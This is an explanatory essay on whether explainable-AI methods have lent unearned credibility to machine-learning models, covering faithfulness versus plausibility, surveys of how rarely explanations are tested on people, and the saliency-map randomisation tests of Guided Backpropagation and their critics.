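# Has Explainability Been Used to Justify Machine-Learning Methods That Do Not Work?

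## What the claim says and what would test it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. A neural network that reads X-rays learns millions of numerical weights from examples, and even its developers cannot tell from those weights why it produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and produce an account of that output, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of scored features or a short text. Critics argue that many of these methods have never passed a serious test, and that the word "explainable" has still made people more willing to trust the methods and the models they are meant to explain.

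Chest X-rays are the standard example. In *CheXNet* (2017), researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia and laid a coloured map over the X-ray "to interpret the network predictions". The last convolutional layer of such a network has a set of small grids, f₁, f₂ and so on, each recording where in the image a learned pattern appears. For each disease c, the network has a weight w_{c,k} for each grid f_k. The map is the weighted sum M_c = Σ_k w_{c,k} f_k, enlarged to the size of the X-ray. Someone who sees a bright patch over one lung next to the word "pneumonia" will easily take the patch as the reason for the prediction.

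A later paper, *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020), used a related heatmap method, Grad-CAM, to judge how well its model could aid clinical decisions. On one scan the model correctly named two conditions, but the map for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) lay where the researchers did not expect it. On other scans the map fell on the diseased area. The researchers concluded that the model's accuracy, coupled with its "precise identification of the disease regions", pointed to possible clinical use. They seem to have given little weight to the misplaced map.

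It is also unclear what such a heatmap is meant to show. *CheXNet* describes its maps as showing the areas most indicative of the disease, while *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* describes similar maps as marking the regions "that contributed most to the model's decision". The first is a claim about the patient and the second is about the network. Either claim could be true without the other, and a reader cannot verify either one just by looking at the heatmap.

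### Two readings of the claim

The complaint that explainability has propped up methods that do not work can mean two things, which call for different evidence.

On what we might call the method reading, the explanation method does not do what people say it does. Researchers present the heatmap as showing which pixels the network relied on, but it shows something else. This could be true even if the network were excellent at finding pneumonia.

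On the credit reading, an explanation leads people to trust a predictor that nobody has shown to work. The heatmap might be accurate about the network, but harm comes when a hospital accepts it as a substitute for checking how often the diagnoses are right. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that people justify both the use of an AI system and its individual decisions by arguing that the system is trustworthy because it is explainable. Mattioli and colleagues find both arguments questionable, because an explanation can mislead or carry no information, and even a good one does not establish that anybody should use the system. There is demand for such justification. In a survey cited by Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical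 decision-making".

Part of the problem is that "trust" is ambiguous. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it without being interpretable. Trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. The credit reading is the worry that people mistake this ease for confidence in performance.

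Neither reading requires anyone to deceive on purpose. Lipton warns that developers may, "deliberately or not", optimise an algorithm to present misleading but plausible explanations. A team can do this by accident if it tries several versions of a heatmap method and keeps the one whose maps look most sensible. Lipton compares this with university admissions, where people have disguised discrimination by attributing decisions to virtues such as "leadership".

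### The terms, applied to one loan

Suppose a bank refuses Maria a loan. She earns €2,500 a month, pays €900 of it towards debts, and moved house in the spring. The bank's model combines several hundred decision trees, too many for a person to follow.

After the refusal, a separate program probes the model and reports "main reason: existing debt". That report is a *post hoc explanation*, meaning one produced after training for a model that was not built to be readable. The bank could instead have used an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual decision rule. Such a model might refuse any applicant whose debt payments exceed 35 per cent of income. Maria's are 36 per cent, so she could check the refusal with a calculator. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers interpretable models wherever they are feasible.

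Lipton's strictest version of readability, which he calls simulatability, requires that a person with the input and the model's parameters can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No type of model is guaranteed to meet this standard. A linear model with thousands of features or a very long rule list could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model actually computes, and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. Suppose the bank's trees relied mainly on Maria's recent move and hardly used her debts. The explanation "existing debt" would then be unfaithful, but it would still look right to any loan officer. Under the definition of plausibility in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with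 their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where a decision has legal consequences, as when a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness therefore has to change something and observe the result. One common test, called erasure, involves setting Maria's debts to zero and running the model again to see whether it still refuses her. Other tests check whether near-identical applicants with the same outcome receive similar explanations, or whether two models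 that always make the same decisions receive the same explanation.

None of these tests is conclusive. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has high debts *or* a recent move, and Maria has both. Erasing her debts then changes nothing, even though the debts alone were enough for a refusal. Chaszczewicz reports the same objection to tests on graph data. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it must be wrong on some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. One counterexample is therefore weak evidence for the method reading. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally sceptical of interpretable models, whose readability they treat as a claim that still needs to be verified.

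Finally, *validation* is a test of whether an explanation serves its intended purpose, and it must be a test the explanation could have failed. Showing Maria's explanation to a loan officer who finds it reasonable does not validate its faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation would have passed too.

### Working for a purpose and an audience

Several people might want to know why the model refused Maria. She wants to know what to change before she applies again, a loan officer needs to decide whether to overrule the refusal, and a developer wants to check whether the model uses information it should ignore. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman lists similar users and argues that the field has never done a good job of establishing what an explanation is supposed to do. It makes little sense to ask whether an explanation method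 works without first naming the user and the task.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explanation which claims to reflect a model usually has to be faithful, but that faithfulness is rarely enough. If the model relied on Maria's age, telling her so would be faithful but would give her nothing to act on, although it might alarm the developer. In their medical example, a heatmap correctly marks a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but adds nothing about the diagnosis or the next step.

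Conversely, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting is unrelated to the model's reasoning, but users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. An experiment that found this improvement would show that the explanations were useful, but not whether they were faithful.

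Lipton complained in 2016 that papers skipped this step. Many of them, he wrote, "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", without defining the term or arguing that their model met the definition. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had managed to write down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that the term was ill-defined, because the motives and technical descriptions in the literature differed and sometimes clashed. He recommended that a paper offering a post hoc explanation fix a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

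Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, supplied a scheme for that evidence. They observed that existing evaluations largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they were fairly tolerant of this, because human beings are the right people to ask whether something is understandable to human beings. (The tolerance cannot stretch to faithfulness, for the reason that Jacovi and Goldberg give.) They then sorted evaluations into three levels:

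- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts experts on the real task. The bank's loan officers would review actual refusals with and without the explanations, and the researchers would count the mistakes they caught. An important baseline is how well an explanation written by a colleague would have served.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Volunteers might read Maria's application and the explanation and predict the model's output, or say what she would have to change to get the loan.
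- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A program computes a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features that the explanation mentions.

The automatic measures take little time and money, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They also accept these measures for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. In general, they say, a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. By this rule, a bank that has only counted the features in its explanations can say that they are short, but not that they help loan officers.

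Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to calculate a limit on how much an explanation could help with its stated purpose. They define a task by an unknown state of the world, a set of actions and a score for each combination of state and action. In their example, a physician decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount in between, which they set at 0.5. Let R_∅ be the best average score for an ideal reasoner who knows only how common the disease is, and R_X the best average score for one who also makes perfect use of each patient's data. The difference R_X − R_∅ is the most that better use of those data could add. On hospital records and chest X-rays, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R_∅, so an explanation could have improved decisions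 to some extent.

They also prove that an explanation Z computed from the patient's data X and the prediction Ŷ adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both: R_{X,Ŷ,Z} = R_{X,Ŷ}. A heatmap contains no information about the patient that was not already in the X-ray and the model's output. If a heatmap helps, it is because human readers overlook things. The direct way to test whether it helps is to give it to some clinicians, withhold it from others and compare their decisions.

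### What would count as evidence

The method reading gains support when an explanation method fails a test of what its proponents claim it does, across many models and inputs. A telling case would be a heatmap that hardly changes after someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The reading loses support when a method passes such tests for a specific purpose, preferably in tests run by people who did not invent it. If nobody has tested a method, that supports only the weaker claim that nobody knows whether it works.

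Mixed results are common and harder to score. Chaszczewicz found a pattern in explanations for images, text and graphs in which researchers demonstrate a method in a simple setting, later experiments cast doubt on it, and further tests disagree with one another, so that it is unclear which variant suits which task. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the tests, which measure different things but are all called tests of faithfulness. A method that fails one of these tests may still be useful for a purpose to which that test is irrelevant.

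The cleanest test of the credit reading would be an experiment that shows people the outputs of an accurate predictor and a poor one, each with and without explanations. If people accept the poor predictor's outputs more often when explanations accompany them, the explanations have made it seem more credible. The reading is wrong for that case if explanations instead make people reject the poor predictor's errors more often.

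Part of this experiment has been done. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited online workers to solve chess puzzles with a computer's recommendations. One group received no explanations, another received empty or "placebic" ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers expected the empty explanations to satisfy people more than none at all, and about as much as the useful ones. They report that the results support their view that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, though they call the study an early analysis. They also cite a small earlier study of a nutrition app, in which empty explanations raised perceived trust about as much as real ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) applies the same three-group design to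 the choice of an age at which to claim Social Security. Because the chess recommendations were good, the chess experiment shows that empty explanations can please people, but not whether they would persuade people to accept a bad predictor.

The credit reading also makes a historical claim, that people have offered explanations in place of evidence about performance. Documents can test this by showing what researchers, vendors or agencies put forward when they argued for using a system, and whether anyone had measured the system's errors in the setting where it would operate. If such measurements exist and show good performance, the predictor deserves credit without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim name postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that run without explanations.

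On either reading of the claim, testimony from satisfied users needs careful interpretation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about three quarters said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. An empty explanation would also produce reports of satisfaction. Such a report is much stronger evidence when the user can name a fault that the explanation revealed and someone has confirmed the fault by other means.

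Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that this asks too much of a young field, since deep learning also advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the meantime, because its predictions became more accurate, and that explanation research lacks a comparable measure.

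## How often explanations are published untested

Explanation research has no agreed measure of progress, but several groups have counted how many of its papers tested an explanation on people. Their figures range from 0.7 to 22 per cent. They vary so much because the groups searched different collections of papers and looked for tests in different ways.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest figure, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers with a phrase like "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237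 described some kind of study with people. Those 128 papers make up 0.7 per cent of the 18,254. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, quotes Suh as saying that they had expected 40 per cent, or perhaps 30.

The team never opened the other 18,001 papers, so the figure assumes that none of them contained a human study. This is unlikely, because many authors describe an experiment in the body of a paper but not in the abstract. The second search could also miss experiments that abstracts do mention. It looked for "human", "user" or a similar word just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study". An abstract announcing "a user study with forty radiologists" would not match on those words, although "user study" is the usual name for such an experiment.

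Suh and colleagues also write that fewer than eight in every 1,000 papers that do not mention people provide evidence from a human study. Their search cannot support this, because all 128 studies they counted came from papers that did mention people.

Two other searches give a rough idea of how many studies Suh and colleagues missed. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), whose search terms did include "user study", found 220 papers with user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 such papers, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues counted. If all 607 were among the 18,254, they would make up 3.3 per cent. This figure is rough because the searches did not draw on the same pool.

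The count of 18,254 papers may also be too high. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these papers use explanations for scientific discovery, where experts can check the proposed principle directly and a study of how well people understand it is probably unnecessary. They believe such papers are a small minority.

They defend the figure by noting that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7 per cent. After a large correction, it would still be true that most papers on explainable AI report no study with people, but the "fewer than 1%" in the title would probably be wrong.

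### Counts from the main conferences

Other groups looked at fewer papers but went beyond the abstract. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They then read the main text of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 22 per cent included a user study, and 33 per cent offered only anecdotal support, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and might have been chosen for that reason.

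Nauta and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field. This means that about 5 per cent of all 312 papers supported their new methods with the kind of evidence that Doshi-Velez and Kim rank highest.

The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, and 58 per cent of the papers included some quantitative evaluation. An earlier review that Nauta and colleagues cite found evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21 per cent of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017. Nauta and colleagues conclude that practice was maturing, but acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have influenced the result. The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent.

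Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose survey of practitioners was discussed earlier, also examined 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three major machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They found that 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent formally defined what they were trying to achieve. In 56 per cent, the authors claimed to have tested whether their explanations were faithful, and in 11 per cent to have run a user study. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) traces the project to a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explainable AI, which Srinivas organised with several of his co-authors and which received few papers about applications.

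Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, read each paper and answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what its authors claimed, not about the quality of the work. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88 per cent). A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 70 and 96 per cent.

The margin matters most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12 per cent of the papers without a user study, the measured figure would be about 12 per cent even if no paper had one. The real error on this question is probably much smaller, because a user study is easy to recognise, but 25 checks spread over twenty questions are too few to confirm that.

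| Count | Papers in the denominator | How they looked for studies with people | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints in Scopus | Phrases in titles and abstracts, then a reading of 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | A language model's answers about each paper | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, from twelve conferences | Researchers' reading of the main text | 22% |

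All three figures can be roughly right because they measure different things. A paper from one of the twelve conferences that describes a user study in its body but not in its abstract would raise the 22 per cent figure and lower the 0.7 per cent figure.

The 22 and 11 per cent figures also don't show a decline over time, because they cover different conferences. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and language processing, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out of their main count. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two such conferences in 2025, they found user studies in about 19 and 20 per cent, close to the older figure. They add that user studies are even more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they left out.

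### Testing without people

A paper without a user study may still test its explanations well. People cannot see whether an explanation is faithful to the network, so asking them is the wrong way to find out. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who would exclude people from the evaluation for this reason. Users tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may favour a method with tidy, familiar-looking output over one that reflects the network more closely.

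Suh and colleagues disagree, at least about methods that claim to make a model understandable to people. They compare an explanation to a signal, and argue that nobody can call it successful without confirming that someone received it and understood it correctly. Many of the papers they faulted argued, for example, that their explanations were short or in plain English. Suh and colleagues point out that even a short text in one's own language can be confusing.

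Both sides have a point, because the tests measure different things. For the method reading of the claim, the more relevant figure is the 56 per cent of papers that claimed to test faithfulness, which leaves 44 per cent that did not. But about half of the 617 papers were mainly about models meant to be interpretable by construction, so it would be wrong to describe the 44 per cent as post hoc explanations that nobody checked. Many researchers regard faithfulness as built into such models, though Jacovi and Goldberg would still want it verified.

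The 56 per cent figure also covers tests of very different quality. Nauta and colleagues listed the automatic tests they found in 361 papers, including 49 that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. About sixty compared explanations with what experts or human annotators would expect to see, which tests plausibility. An explanation could do well on such a test by marking the lung in every X-ray, regardless of what the network relied on.

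About thirty papers used a version of erasure, in which researchers remove input features one at a time, in the order of their scores, and measure how quickly the model's output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing the top features should change the output more than removing features at random. Only five papers used a randomised control, in which researchers scramble the model's internal values and check that the explanation changes too. Nauta and colleagues note that passing this check is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

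### Explanations taken off the shelf

Most people who use an explanation method download a program that someone else wrote, run it on their own model and publish the output. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) examined papers of this kind from 2016 to 2022. They looked for papers that applied a model to a practical problem, called it explainable or interpretable, and mentioned SHAP or LIME, two popular programs that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction.

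Of the 187 papers that qualified, 152, or 81 per cent, contained no evaluation of the explanations. Mainali and Weber set a lenient standard, accepting any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations, including a case study. Of the 152 papers, 92 used SHAP. Only 10 of the 102 SHAP papers contained an evaluation, compared with 16 of the 49 in which researchers proposed their own approach. People seem to check a method less often when it comes as ready-made software.

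Mainali and Weber argue that a good result in one application does not carry over to another, because feature scores vary a great deal in quality between applications. On this view, Maria's bank would learn little about its own loan model from a successful trial of SHAP on hospital records. This is a convincing reason to repeat the tests when decisions have serious consequences, though it also depends on how similar the two applications are. A team that reuses a method on nearly identical data may need only a brief check.

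Mainali and Weber included only papers that were free to read, one of them did the full-text review, and they do not claim to have been exhaustive. They also required papers to mention SHAP or LIME, so the 81 per cent figure cannot be generalised to explanation research as a whole.

Even so, this count comes closest to the complaint about the word "explainable". In these papers, researchers called a model explainable after running a program whose output they had not evaluated. The 81 per cent therefore shows people claiming explainability without checking it. Mainali and Weber did not record how accurate the models were, so the figure cannot show whether people used explainability to promote predictors that fail.

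### The quality of the user studies

When researchers do test explanations on people, the studies are often weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the human studies in the 607 papers they examined lacked things such as a baseline, a placebo explanation, a discussion of limitations or enough detail to reproduce the work. The participants and tasks also tended to have little in common with the real users and setting.

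According to Shymanski and colleagues, most studies in the field use a simple survey to compare the researchers' own explanations with no explanation at all. The lack of placebo explanations is a serious problem. If the results of Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment generalize, a method that produced empty sentences could also come out ahead in such a survey, and the researchers could not tell.

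Suh and colleagues found similar faults in the 128 papers that passed their test. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students to assess tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many of the questions were also so easy that passing them hardly counts as validation. Participants might have to say yes or no to whether they found the method explainable, or choose between the authors' explanation and an alternative with obvious logical flaws.

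The counts therefore err in both directions. Suh and colleagues missed many studies, so their figure is too low, but they and the other groups also counted studies that could not have shown an explanation method to fail. Nobody has counted how many papers contain a user study with a placebo, realistic tasks and the right participants, but the findings of Pičulin and colleagues suggest there are few.

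### What practitioners report

Published papers might give too gloomy a picture if the useful work happens inside companies that do not publish it. Srinivas says his group surveyed researchers and practitioners partly to look into this possibility. The survey cannot settle the question because, of the 34 people who had used post hoc methods, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry.

Three quarters of the respondents (26 people) still said that the explanations had helped at least moderately, and only one said that they had not helped at all. But 15 people (44.1 per cent) also said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven people found the explanations helpful without knowing how to judge their quality.

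The other answers suggest how this can happen. Eighteen respondents had picked their method because it was easy to use or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, which again mostly tests plausibility. Another eight had not checked. Five of them expected the explanations to be right because they matched what the respondents already thought, and three were not sure.

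The benefits may still have been real. Eighteen of the respondents wanted to debug or improve a model. A developer can follow up a suspicious explanation by inspecting the data or retraining the model, and will soon find out if it was a false lead. Twenty respondents, some of them the same people, wanted to increase trust. An unchecked explanation is more worrying for that purpose, because a user who trusts a model more because of a wrong explanation may never learn that it was wrong. Srinivas describes the respondents as "somewhat optimistic" but unable to quantify the benefit.

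He also admits that his own group's papers do not always meet the standards in the checklist it now recommends. Some omissions have practical causes. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because these studies are slow and expensive, and Suh and colleagues accept that it is hard to recruit experts unconnected to the project.

Untested explanations may still be correct. Some of the 92 unevaluated uses of SHAP may have identified exactly the features the model relied on, and others may have been badly wrong. We cannot determine how many were right or wrong from a count of missing tests. Suh and colleagues compare publishing such explanations to selling a drug without clinical trials, however strongly the company believes in it. Some such drugs would work, but the company would have no right to say so in advance, and a doctor would have no good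 reason to prescribe them.

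## Saliency maps that barely changed when the network was randomised

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image for its part in a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested these maps by replacing the learned weights of several image-recognition networks with random numbers and producing the maps again. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its maps should look quite different. Some did, but a popular method called Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps as before.

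### How the maps are computed

The simplest saliency map is a *gradient map*. For an image x, the network computes a score S for each label, such as "cat". The gradient ∂S/∂x has an entry for every pixel, giving the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program calculates all the entries in one pass by *backpropagation*, which starts at the score and works back through the layers to the image, multiplying by each layer's rate of change. Pixels with large entries, positive or negative, appear bright on the map.

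Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and a map for a photograph of a cat may look like a cloud of dots. Guided Backpropagation gives a much cleaner picture by slightly changing how the backward pass handles the network's ReLUs, units that output their input y if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let R be the gradient that arrives at a ReLU from the layer above.

- For a gradient map, the program passes R on if y > 0, and passes on zero otherwise.
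- For Guided Backpropagation, it passes R on only if y > 0 and R > 0, and passes on zero otherwise.

Suppose three ReLUs have inputs of 2, −1 and 4, and the gradients arriving at them are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.3. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.3, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0. The third unit was active, and a stronger output from it would have lowered the score for "cat", but Guided Backpropagation leaves it out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method therefore cannot identify negative influences on the output.

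Grad-CAM, like *CheXNet*, works with the small grids in the last convolutional layer. *CheXNet* took the weight of each grid f_k from the network's final layer, which works only for certain network architectures. Grad-CAM instead uses a weight α_{c,k}, the average over the grid of the gradient of the score for label c with respect to f_k. The map is ReLU(Σ_k α_{c,k} f_k), where ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Because the grids are small, the enlarged map consists of a few blurry patches. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this map, pixel by pixel, by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

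### Why the weights should matter

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea behind their test with a two-feature model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose Maria's bank used such a model to score risk, where x₁ is her monthly debt payments in hundreds of euros and x₂ is the number of times she has recently moved house. Maria pays €900 a month and has moved once, so x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 1. If the trained weights are 0.5 and 3, the gradient is (0.5, 3), so one more move would raise her score six times as much as another €100 of monthly debt payments.

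If we replace the weights with two random numbers, say −1.2 and 0.4, the gradient becomes (−1.2, 0.4) and the explanation changes completely, as it should. A method that gave the same explanation for both models would give the bank no information about what its model had learned.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. For Maria this gives (4.5, 3) with the trained weights and (−10.8, 0.4) with the random ones. The score for debt changes sign, but it is the larger of the two in absolute value both times, partly because the debt input is 9 and the other input is 1. The same thing happens with images, which complicates one of the results below.

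### The two tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues gave the layer nearest the output random weights and recomputed the maps for the same images. They then did the same to the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

They ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on two smaller types of network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). To compare the maps from before and after, they used four measures:

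- the rank correlation between the two maps, which is high if they put the pixels in the same order of importance
- the same correlation after removing the signs of the scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- a correlation based on the direction of edges in the two maps.

As a calibration, they also compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures came out close to zero.

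Randomising the network's weights substantially changed its gradient maps, and Adebayo and colleagues say it did the same to Grad-CAM maps. They write that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of model degradation". They also tested a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same with random weights as with trained ones.

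Whether Grad-CAM passed depended on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed high and clustered with those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. This method averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images. The shape of a photographed bird remained visible in its maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. The unsigned rank correlation also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. As with Maria's debts, this happened because random weights scramble the signs, but multiplying by the input leaves an imprint of the image. Someone who looks only at unsigned maps might not notice that anything is wrong.

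In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of those images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

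Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would look plausible to someone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. The abstract says that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". The Guided Backpropagation results don't fully support the second half of that claim.

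Adebayo and colleagues also compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a trained model. The outputs looked strikingly similar, and the closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector marks the outline of a bird very well. A person who knows that the network classified the image as a bird may then mistake the outline for the reason for that classification, even though the edge detector had no access to the network.

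### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already worked out why this happens. They considered a small convolutional network with random weights. Such a network compares each patch y of the image with many filters w₁, w₂ and so on. Filter i is active if w_i · y > 0, and it then affects the score through a further weight V_i. For a single patch, the Guided Backpropagation map is proportional to

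Σ_i max(V_i, 0) · w_i, summed over the active filters.

Each active filter forms an angle of less than 90 degrees with the patch y. The filters are otherwise random, so when we add up many of them, the parts perpendicular to y cancel and what remains points in the direction of y. The coefficients max(V_i, 0) are never negative, so they cannot flip a filter to point away from y. The sum is therefore roughly a multiple of y, and putting all the patches together gives back the original image.

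A gradient map uses V_i instead of max(V_i, 0). Random weights are negative as often as positive, so the contributions of the active filters cancel and only noise remains. Discarding the negative gradients therefore explains both why the maps look sharp and why they barely change when the network is randomised.

The averaging requires enough filters, but not very many, because each covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues calculate that for filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to recover the patch with an error below 0.1. In a network where every unit was connected to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

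The proof covers random weights. Nie and colleagues found that in trained networks, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. With random weights, their version of VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of a cat photograph, while the trained version left out much of the background. The learned filters had removed patches without certain patterns, such as edges. The maps therefore seem to depend to some degree on the learned filters, which fits poorly with the statement that Guided Backpropagation maps do not change at all.

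Guided Backpropagation maps, however, depend very little on the label they are supposed to explain. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen labels and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was much smaller for Guided Backpropagation than for gradient maps. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's label to "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

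A saliency map that would have been much the same for "busby" cannot explain why the network answered "panda" instead. For anyone who wants that explanation, this is probably a worse problem than the maps barely changing when the network's weights were randomised.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove a similar theorem under weaker assumptions and for several other methods that alter the backward pass. They give the result a less damning interpretation, arguing that the maps of such methods show which information from the image the network uses, and that people are wrong to read them as scores for each pixel's importance. This may well be a better use for the maps, but it is more modest than what many users have in mind.

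### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images Adebayo and colleagues chose almost guaranteed that the maps would barely change. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may well respond most strongly to the digit too, because the rest of the image is blank. The two maps would then agree even if the method were perfectly faithful. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

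Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always used the label of the picture that came from one fixed group of five categories. A network that had learned this task needed only the espresso to predict the label.

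On these tasks, both gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. For the trained networks, both methods highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while an untrained network's maps covered both pictures. This disproves the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the model, and shows that the method can sometimes locate the object that matters.

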